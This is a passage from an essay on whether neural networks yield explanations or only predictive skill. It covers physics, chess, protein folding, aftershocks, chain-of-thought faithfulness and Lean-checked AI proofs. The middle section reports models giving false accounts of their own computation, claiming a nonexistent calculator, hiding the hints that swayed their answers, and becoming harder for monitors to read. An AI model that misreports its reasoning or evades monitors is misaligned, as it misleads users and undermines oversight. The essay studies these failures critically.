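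A result with the board game Othello helps explain how a model can predict orbits so well without the law behind them. Networks trained on records of games almost always produced legal moves. When researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board from the moves played, it often misplaced pieces, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board were frequently the same as on the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board for its original task. Astronomers similarly used Kepler's ellipses to predict the positions of planets without reference to any force.

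The experiment shows that a network can make excellent predictions, even in new solar systems, without having learned the law. This counts against the suggestion that wide success is evidence that a network contains an explanation. The experiment doesn't rule out that transformers could learn such a law with different training.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the earlier team had encoded positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring intervals were no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, the transformer's internal values for points on a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly would struggle to calculate distances, and even more to calculate forces.

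Using plain numbers for positions solved that problem, though the researchers also had to add random noise during training to stop errors from building up. The network still wasn't Newtonian when it could use the previous 100 positions. Its internal values matched the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the previous two positions, its internal values matched the forces better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the forces.

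The reason is in the mathematics of motion. Over a short time step Δt, a body's next position is approximately

next = now + (now − previous) + a × Δt²

The body repeats its last step, with a correction for the acceleration a, which comes from the force. A network that receives only two positions needs the acceleration to predict the next one correctly, because it can't extend a long curve of past positions.

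This is another, weaker case of "explanation in". Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. They describe this choice as a general assumption that the future depends on the immediate past. That is fair, but someone studying an unknown subject wouldn't know how much of the past to include. Their simulations were also simpler than the earlier ones because the sun's pull was equally strong in every system, so the network didn't need to learn how gravity depends on mass.

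They found the forces with linear probes, which test whether some weighted sum of a network's internal values matches a quantity the researchers have chosen, so a probe can't find a quantity nobody has thought of. A match also doesn't show that the network uses the quantity, which is why Vafa's team preferred to test how their transformer handled a new task.

The networks with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. This is a problem for discovering laws this way, since anyone who kept only the network with the best score would have chosen Kepler's description of orbits over Newton's.

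### Chess ideas without a formula

Much of what networks learn can't be written as a formula short enough to be useful. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Players have learned a good deal by watching it, for example that it often advances the pawns at the edge of the board. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) wanted to find ideas that people had not noticed and teach them to grandmasters.

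The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, so that a weighted sum of that activity measures how strongly the concept is present. AlphaZero searches through many continuations before it moves. The researchers took one that it preferred and some that it rejected, and looked for a small set of weights that gave the preferred one the higher sum at every step. The direction defined by those weights might represent the reason for the preference. They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, because the stronger version had presumably learned something relevant to those positions that the weaker one had not.

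This produced many candidates, most of them useless, familiar or specific to one position. To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this version learned more from those positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest by keeping only concepts that they could describe better in terms of AlphaZero's games than in terms of games between strong human players. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both steps.

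The researchers turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles and tested them with four of the world's top grandmasters. The players first tried to find the best moves on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one position, most players would capture a pawn and continue attacking on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

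Only four grandmasters took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this sort of puzzle. Comparing them with grandmasters who had studied random AlphaZero positions, as the researchers did for the student network, would help show how much. It would also be useful to know whether the players won more games afterwards, since the score measured agreement with AlphaZero.

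The experiment is still good evidence that people can learn some of what a network has learned. It is less clear whether the grandmasters gained a rationale. The researchers never put the concept into words for them and relied on their ability to generalise from examples, so the puzzles tested a skill, learned much as Ryle's boy learned to follow the rules. But a grandmaster who sees why the queen should retreat can usually say something about the reason, and the players' comments suggested that they did understand the plans. They can also check the plans, because AlphaZero's calculations show how White would answer each of Black's main replies. Anyone can play through those lines to see whether White comes out ahead.

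### Protein shapes and protein folding

The most successful scientific use of deep learning so far is predicting the shapes of proteins, and it shows how far prediction can get ahead of explanation. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. That shape largely determines what the protein does. In 2020 DeepMind entered another network, AlphaFold 2, in a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error along the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

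Predicting a protein's final shape is a different problem from explaining how the chain folds into it. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that the chain can't find its shape by trying every arrangement. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, arrangements. At ten trillion a second, trying them all would take about 10²⁷ years, but many proteins fold in less than a second. Researchers agree that forces within the chain guide it towards its final shape, but they disagree about the route. Walter Englander and Leland Mayne argue that a protein folds through a definite series of steps, in which each piece helps the next one form. William Eaton and Peter Wolynes argue that molecules of the same protein take many different routes.

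AlphaFold 2 hasn't settled this, and its method helps explain why. Besides the protein's own sequence, it uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. With enough of these clues, a model can predict the final shape without any information about the forces involved or the order of the folding steps.

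Some researchers think that the network has learned some physics as well. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that it could distinguish good candidate shapes from bad ones without any related sequences, and suggested that it had learned to approximate a shape's energy. In the same year, Carlos Outeiral and colleagues compared the intermediate shapes from several prediction programs, including AlphaFold 2, with laboratory evidence about how real proteins fold. The programs captured a little of this information but did worse than a simple rule based on features such as chain length. Both results could be right, because a network could recognise a protein's lowest-energy shape without modelling how the protein reaches it.

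Biologists use the predictions anyway, and they are right to, because a predicted shape is a clear claim about a molecule that laboratories can test. Crystallographers, who work out shapes from the way crystals scatter X-rays, often start from AlphaFold's prediction and refine it until it accounts for their measurements. A badly wrong prediction won't fit, so when one does fit, the measurements are evidence for the shape independent of AlphaFold, though people still can't explain why the chain folds that way.

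### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that critics of opaque networks often overlook this kind of use. He relies on a distinction in the philosophy of science between discovery, which is how somebody comes to think of a hypothesis, and justification, which is how people show that it deserves belief. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring shape while dreaming of a snake biting its tail. Chemists would accept the ring even if he had invented the story. In Duede's view, an opaque network is likewise harmless as a source of ideas if scientists then support those ideas in some other way.

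Beisbart accepts that networks are useful for discovery and says his doubts concern justification. Gillies's argument is also much weaker here, because once people have extracted a claim they can understand, they can try to fit it into what they know, whatever the network's weights look like. The argument still explains why they have to extract a claim first.

One of Duede's examples is a network with about 13,000 weights that Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. On the ranking measure used for SleepFM, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the standard method, which calculates how the earthquake changes the stress on nearby faults. The researchers then compared the network's outputs with other measures of stress and found that a few simple ones, including a quantity that engineers use to predict when metal will give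 way, each accounted for more than 98% of the variation. This comparison led them to quantities that seismologists had mostly not used to predict aftershocks.

The hypothesis was easy to understand, so other people could object to it more precisely than they could have objected to the network's 13,000 weights. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a model with only two adjustable numbers predicted aftershocks as well as the network. They did about as well without stress, using only the distance from the earthquake and how far the ground had slipped. The network may therefore have learned little more than that aftershocks happen close to big earthquakes.

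Of the five tests, extraction helps most with the first, because it replaces something nobody can follow with something people can. It also helps with the fourth, because people can work out what a formula implies for cases far from the data and check whether it fails there. But extraction doesn't ensure that the result explains anything. The formula for gravity explains the orbits because it describes a force, and Newton's laws connect forces with motion. The stress formula might be only a description, as Balmer's was until Bohr derived it.

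New work has to show whether the claim holds beyond the original cases and provide reason to think it correct. Scientists had done that work for Newton's law centuries before anyone trained a network, so rediscovering the law is an easy test of the method. Relying on fit is particularly risky with a new formula. A program that searches a hundred million candidates will tend to choose one that fits chance features of its data as well as the pattern, so the formula will usually fit those data better than any others. Seismologists can avoid this problem by publishing their formula, with every number fixed, and testing it on the next large earthquakes. They should publish the distance rule beside it, because the aftershocks will be evidence for the role of stress only if the stress formula predicts them better than the distance rule does.

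## Reasons that language models state in words

The researchers who studied aftershocks had to compare their network's outputs with several measures of stress before they had a hypothesis to discuss. People who use a language model can skip this step, because they can ask it "why?" and get an answer in ordinary sentences. This wasn't possible with the networks in Gillies's main examples. If the answers are good enough, language models are a large exception to his thesis.

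Such an answer could be a rationale for the claim, a faithful explanation of how the model reached it, or both. An answer can easily be one without the other because of how models produce answers.

### How a model produces a reason

A language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text. The network calculates a probability for each possible next token from everything in the conversation so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It has no separate step for inspecting its earlier calculations and reporting on them. Developers first train the network to continue texts written by people, which contain many explanations, and then to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. They can seldom compare an explanation with what happened inside the network.

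If the user asks for a reason after the model has answered, the reason it gives can't have helped produce the answer. But the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to do it at length. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next calculation, so the text can help produce the answer, as written figures help with long multiplication.

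Even then, the text may not describe what the network is doing. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which this can happen, and each calls for a different test:

- The network may have settled on an answer already, so that the reasoning only justifies it. Researchers test for this by putting something in the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.
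- The network may need the extra rounds of calculation that come with writing more tokens, while the words themselves don't describe those calculations. Here researchers delete or alter some steps and see whether the answer changes.
- The exact choice of words may carry hidden information, as in a coded letter. If so, rewording the text without changing its meaning should make the answers worse.

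### Carrying the one

The earlier sum, 36 + 59, is a simple case of an unfaithful explanation. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets the answer, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) retells the case for general readers. They found two paths. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a total near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. The network then combines the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

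The researchers asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but when they traced the calculation in that conversation, the researchers found the same two paths as before.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. If this is right, the model would probably have given the same explanation even if it had memorised the answer to every two-digit sum, or used the clock method that Nanda's team found in a smaller network. Its explanation would then be no evidence of how it adds.

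In that case the explanation came after the answer, but the researchers also traced reasoning that the model wrote before answering. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64 as a step in a longer problem, its written steps were faithful to its internal computation, in which features for the square root of 64 were active. The model can't calculate the cosine of 23,423 internally. In one attempt, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

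In another attempt, the prompt included a claim that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the network worked backwards, divided 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written steps led to the new one. With the square root, the steps ended at the correct value whatever the user suggested.

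The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees. Anyone with a calculator could have found the mistake, but only by checking the number, because the sentence containing it looked just like a genuine step in a calculation.

### Hints that change the answer

Tracing a single answer takes hours, so most evidence about faithfulness comes from experiments in which researchers plant a hint. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after a few worked examples. In one version, the right answer to every example was option A. The models then chose A more often on the new question, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice and didn't mention the pattern.

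Those models wrote fairly short reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint. These were a suggestion from the user, an answer the model had apparently given earlier, a visual mark beside one option, an answer hidden in the formatting code, a grading program that revealed the answer, and a message saying that someone had obtained the answer improperly.

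The researchers counted only the questions on which a hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option. If a hint does this on 200 questions out of 1,000, and the reasoning mentions the hint on 50 of those 200, the rate of acknowledgement is 25%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the overall rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives a figure of 1–20% for the same work, a range that probably refers to particular kinds of hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that reasoning models sometimes even stated that they saw no hint in the question.

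Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, giving 41,832 answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

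So unfaithful reasoning isn't inevitable in language models, but the exact figures depend on how acknowledgements are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, some of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. Rates of 39% in one experiment and 89.9% in another therefore don't establish that DeepSeek's models improved by fifty points.

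Young also ran a keyword search, which found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. Part of the gap may instead arise because final answers are short and because a keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions a hint without admitting to following it. Whatever the cause, users who see only the final answer will usually get no warning that a hint may have influenced it.

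Models may also have learned which influences are worth mentioning. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Users would want to know about the harmful hints, but the helpful ones matter too, because a right answer that came from a hint is little evidence that the model can solve the next puzzle without one.

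### Unfaithful or incomplete

In all these experiments, reasoning counts as unfaithful if it leaves out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think this is too strict. A network performs so many calculations at once that any explanation in sentences has to leave most of them out. Reasoning that omits the hint may still report other things that influenced the answer, so it could be incomplete without being false.

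One study tested three fairly small models with hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful. When this "unfaithful" reasoning was replaced with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had some effect on it even though it didn't mention the hint. A further analysis found that hints influenced the answer partly by changing the written reasoning.

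They also generated many answers to the same question, to see whether the hint would come up eventually. If c of n samples mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k samples chosen at random mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the professor's suggestion, one model reached nearly 0.9 with 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For hints in the formatting code or in visual marks, extra samples made little difference.

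Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But a low rate of mention per sample could produce their figure. If each sample had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. Most users read one explanation, which would then omit the hint 87% of the time. Chen's team also found that reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted the hint, so a lack of space can't fully explain the omissions.

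They are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning worthless, but the experimenters counted only cases in which the hint had changed the answer, so reasoning that omitted it left out something decisive. If a bank's letter to Lucie listed her income and late payments but omitted the French film fans who had changed the decision, she probably wouldn't be satisfied with being told that the letter was incomplete.

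### Reasoning that needs fewer words

Written reasoning is most likely to matter when a model can't do the task without it. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) measured how much models can work out with no written steps, using more than 30,000 questions from 43 collections. Its measure was the time a person needs for tasks that a model gets right half the time, which was a little over three minutes for GPT-5.5. The figure has doubled roughly every year for six years, and the paper's middle forecast, which Gould and Ward call very uncertain, is that it could pass 25 minutes by 2030.

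An expert can answer many of the questions people ask language models, such as whether a rash looks like shingles, within three minutes. A model may be able to answer such questions without writing out any reasoning, in which case the reasoning it does write may have no influence on the answer. On longer tasks, the model probably still has to do some of the work in its written reasoning.

The reasoning a model states is of practical interest to developers because they use programs that read it for signs of misbehaviour. They call a model "monitorable" if such programs work well on it. Monitorability requires less than a faithful explanation, since a text can omit most of what happened and still reveal that the model was about to cheat on a test.

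Even this weaker property seems to be declining. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what the reasoning contains. The company's technical report calls the decrease "substantial". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes it as saying that the decline appears at most output lengths, so the decline isn't just a result of Astra writing less.

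OpenAI adds that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall, and that the evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which the company told it to try. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. Although these tests don't show that Astra's ordinary explanations are false, they do show that its written reasoning is a weaker check on the model than it was, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request could also make it look clean for other reasons.

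Other companies' results are mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind finds its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning is still readable. Anthropic's tests keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. The companies run these tests themselves and use different measures, so outsiders can't easily compare the results. Davies and Bearman want developers to let qualified outsiders read the full reasoning instead of summaries, and to publish scores on several tests of faithfulness.

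### What a model can put into words

The experiments so far compare a model's words with its answers. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside the models to find out which parts of their activity they can put into words at all. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the network's activity affects the final layer, at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand varied texts:

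J = average of ∂h′/∂h

Here h is the activity at the layer under study and h′ is the activity at the final layer. Combining J with the model's output weights gives, for each word in the vocabulary, a pattern of activity that tends to make the model produce that word if the occasion arises. Averaging filters out patterns that lead to the word in only one context.

These patterns can be active even when the model doesn't produce the word. In one prompt, the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" became active, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

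But the model does a great deal without using these patterns. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. When it had to continue the passage, however, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers got similar results with eight passages. The model used different representations to answer questions about the language and to write in it.

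In a second experiment, the model continued text that was broken into lines of about equal length, and it started new lines at roughly the right place. No patterns for numbers were active as it did so. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number patterns appeared, and for one passage the model answered 46. Changing those patterns changed its answer to 65, but a similar change had no effect on where it broke the lines. So the model could report the right length, but the representation behind its report played no part in the line breaking that the length would explain.

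The reportable patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the network's activity. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, models can use correct grammar and recall simple facts without them. The patterns matter more for problems that need several steps. When the researchers suppressed the strongest patterns, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Accuracy on mathematical problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, which suggests that the written steps stored results the network would otherwise have had to keep internally. This is some of the best evidence that a chain of thought can help a model reach its answer.

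Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds only concepts that a single token can name, so it may miss part of what a model could report. The line-length experiment also shows that information can become reportable when someone asks for it. But the results make it easier to understand how a model can give a fluent, unfaithful explanation without any attempt to deceive, since it may not be able to put into words the calculation that produced the answer.

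### Good reasons that played no part

People can still use a model's stated reasons as a rationale without assuming that they are faithful. The schoolbook explanation of 36 + 59 misdescribes how the network computes the sum, but it is an excellent reason to believe that the answer is 95. Anyone can follow it, it shows why the sum comes out as it does, and it works for other numbers. The rules of arithmetic support it independently of anything the model has learned. Duede's point about discovery and justification applies here too, except that the model supplies a candidate justification along with the claim.

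People still have to check the candidate, including its factual premises. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named the 2012 ImageNet paper, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote. A reader who knows the field will notice the error at once, and anyone else can look it up. A reader who does neither fails the fifth test, because she has no reason to think the sentences supporting the claim are correct. They may even leave her worse off than a bare number would, if their fluency persuades her not to check. Formal proofs avoid much of this difficulty, since a simple program can check every step.

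If a hint leads a model to a wrong answer in mathematics, the argument for that answer must contain a false premise or a bad step, which a careful enough reader can find. Many practical questions don't have this safeguard. Suppose an employer asks a language model to choose between a man with more experience and a woman with better qualifications. The model recommends the man and explains that experience matters most in this job. If the employer had swapped the two names, the model might have recommended the man again and explained that qualifications matter most. Both explanations are reasonable and free of errors. Turpin's team found similar cases in 2023, when models gave answers that fitted social stereotypes and justified them on other grounds.

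A reason can therefore support a decision without showing that the model was free of bias. Imagine that Lucie's bank replaces SmartCredit with a language model, which refuses her a mortgage, citing four missed payments last year. She did miss them, and the bank's rules allow refusal after three. The refusal has a rationale that she can check and dispute. But the bank may often make exceptions, and the model may recommend fewer of them for people who follow fans of French film. She would then not have had the same chance as other applicants, even if everything in her refusal letter were true.

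The bank can find out whether a liking for French films affects the model's decisions by running the same applications twice with only that detail changed. More explanations from the model won't settle the question. If the model refuses 240 of 1,000 applicants when the detail is absent and 300 when it is present, the detail affects its decisions, whatever reasons appear in the 60 or more letters that changed. The bank would learn this from the pattern of decisions, as Young learned about hints, but it would first have to think of testing that detail.

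### Shoppers and stockings

People also give reasons that did not influence what they did. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked passers-by to pick the best. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked whether it could have influenced them, almost everyone said no.

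Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account of oneself without intending to deceive. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often don't observe the causes of their choices, but infer plausible ones from commonly held ideas about choices. As evidence, they pointed out that people who had only heard an experiment described tended to suggest the same reasons as its participants. Anthropic gave a similar account of the addition case, in which the model's explanation came from what people generally say about sums.

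The comparison supports Buckner's complaint that critics hold networks to a standard people don't meet. But later critics of Nisbett and Wilson argued that the experiments had concentrated on influences people were unlikely to notice, and that people report the steps of a deliberate calculation much better. A child who says she carried the one has usually carried it, because she learned the method and the explanation together. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned them separately, so its saying that it carried the one is poor evidence that it did. People who judge a model's explanations as they would a person's will therefore trust some that they shouldn't.

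If developers penalise a model during training for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out of the text while behaving as before. Davies and Bearman mention this as one of the threats to monitoring. The risk has no close human equivalent because, although people also learn to hide their motives, nobody adjusts their brains directly based on what they say.

In other respects, a model is easier to investigate than a shopper. Researchers can delete its written reasoning, alter one step or swap one internal pattern, and then rerun the model from the same starting point. The bank can similarly give the model two versions of Lucie's application that differ in one line, whereas a loan officer reading the second version would probably remember the first.

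## Proofs that can be checked without trusting the network

A mathematical proof has to contain everything that supports the theorem, unlike a refusal letter, which may leave out what really counted against Lucie. The proof's validity therefore doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. Networks now produce many proofs, and this is the strongest case against the view that deep learning gives people only knowledge how.

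People can check a proof by reading it, but this is slow and they miss mistakes. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several answers that had at first looked credible. A computer can check a proof instead if someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, where every symbol has an exact meaning. Most of the recent work with AI uses a language called Lean.

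### The sum of two even numbers

A whole number is even if it is twice some whole number. So if a and b are even, there are whole numbers m and n such that a = 2m and b = 2n. Then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number, so a + b is even too. In Lean, the theorem and its proof look like this:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
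    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines, up to ":= by", are the statement. The variables a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and ∃ means "there is". The two assumptions, ha and hb, are that a and b are each twice some number, and the claim is that their sum is too. The rest is the proof. The "obtain" lines give the name m to half of a and n to half of b. The last line uses m + n as the number k, replaces a and b with 2m and 2n, and multiplies out 2(m + n) by the distributive law, named Nat.mul_add in Lean. The two sides of the equation are then identical.

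If the author had typed m * n instead of m + n, Lean would have reported an error. For example, if a = 2 and b = 4, then m is 1 and n is 2, so 2 × m × n is 4, but a + b is 6.

Commands such as "obtain" and "rw" are called tactics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain that tactics are small programs that help build a "proof term", which encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. A separate part of Lean, the kernel, then checks this term. *OptProver* (2026) describes the kernel as a small program that checks every inference. A faulty tactic may make a good proof fail, but it can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel rejects any invalid term.

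Users still have to trust the kernel, though they can run other checkers written by different people. They also have to look out for two loopholes. Lean's keyword "sorry" fills a gap in an unfinished proof, and an author can add new axioms, including one that asserts the theorem itself. Software can find both.

The kernel receives no information about who wrote a proof, so it would accept those six lines whether they came from a student or a network with a trillion weights. A network that had learned to pick its steps by a superficial cue, as the horse classifier relied on a watermark, would probably fail to prove many theorems, but any proof that passed the check would be as good as a mathematician's. Unlike a medical forecast, a theorem doesn't depend on the network's record, because it rests on axioms and definitions, as Leibniz thought demonstrative science should.

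### From AlphaProof to open problems

AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, treats proving a theorem rather like a game of chess. The position is what the prover may assume and what remains to be proved, and each move is a tactic. A network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how much work is left, and a search program tries the promising tactics in Lean.

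The network first learned from about 300,000 steps in proofs written by people. It then practised on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had made by translating about a million problems from ordinary language. Many translations were probably wrong, but this did little harm because the network could still practise proving or disproving the mistranslated problems. Lean checked every attempt, so nobody had to supply the answers.

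At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest. Together with a second system for geometry, it reached the standard of a silver medal, although the computation took days and people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later systems solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. One of them, AxiomProver, also formalised solutions to open research problems, as did a system from the company Harmonic.

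Those open problems come from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, keeps a database of his problems. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had only found solutions that were already in print. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" in the database means that Bloom himself doesn't know of a solution. A formal checker wouldn't have caught the error, because it tests whether a proof is valid and not whether it is new.

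The research institute Epoch AI has since made a stricter test. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems that Bloom chose from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Epoch AI later listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions found with or without AI.

These problems are an unusually clean test of knowledge how, because the models could hardly have memorised answers that nobody knew when Epoch chose the problems, and a shortcut that produced an invalid proof would score nothing. Each success also gives people something they can check, unlike a correct label on a photograph.

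### What outsiders have confirmed

The companies' own announcements are harder to judge. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from Astra, which was then unreleased. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the arguments and that staff helped write them up and formalise them in Lean. Bloom called the results "big news", though SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none had been peer reviewed. Experts who read the papers told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit.

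On 6 October OpenAI released far more, 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that "many" of the proofs came with Lean versions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share at 42% in *On mass-produced math*. They add that OpenAI claims complete solutions for 63% of the groups, and that the model tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced a publishable result for roughly one in eleven.

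A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in its own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A formal checker catches errors of this kind.

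More than half the results had no Lean proof at that point, so readers have to treat them like any other argument a language model writes in ordinary language. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the release to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

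A formal check can be strong evidence even when no mathematician has reviewed the whole argument. In November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a conjecture from 1979 about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, but found no public record of a full review by mathematicians. It seems very unlikely that all three checkers share a fault that let this proof through. A mismatch between the formal statement and the conjecture is more likely, and running more checkers would not detect it.

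### Checking the right statement

The theorem about even numbers shows how such a mismatch can arise. Suppose the author had declared a and b as fractions instead of natural numbers. With a small change to the proof, Lean would still accept the file, and the theorem would still be named even_add_even. But it would no longer be about even numbers, because every fraction is twice some fraction. By this definition 3 would count as even, since it is twice 1.5.

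Someone therefore has to read the statement and all the definitions it uses. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but in research it takes an expert. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

The proof can also differ from the text that comes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the famous problem of whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, the equations of fluid motion used in weather simulations, always stay well behaved. OpenAI's answer was that they don't, and it published a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that they don't correspond. For example, one estimate in OpenAI's paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while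 the closest result in Lean requires five and uses a different calculation.

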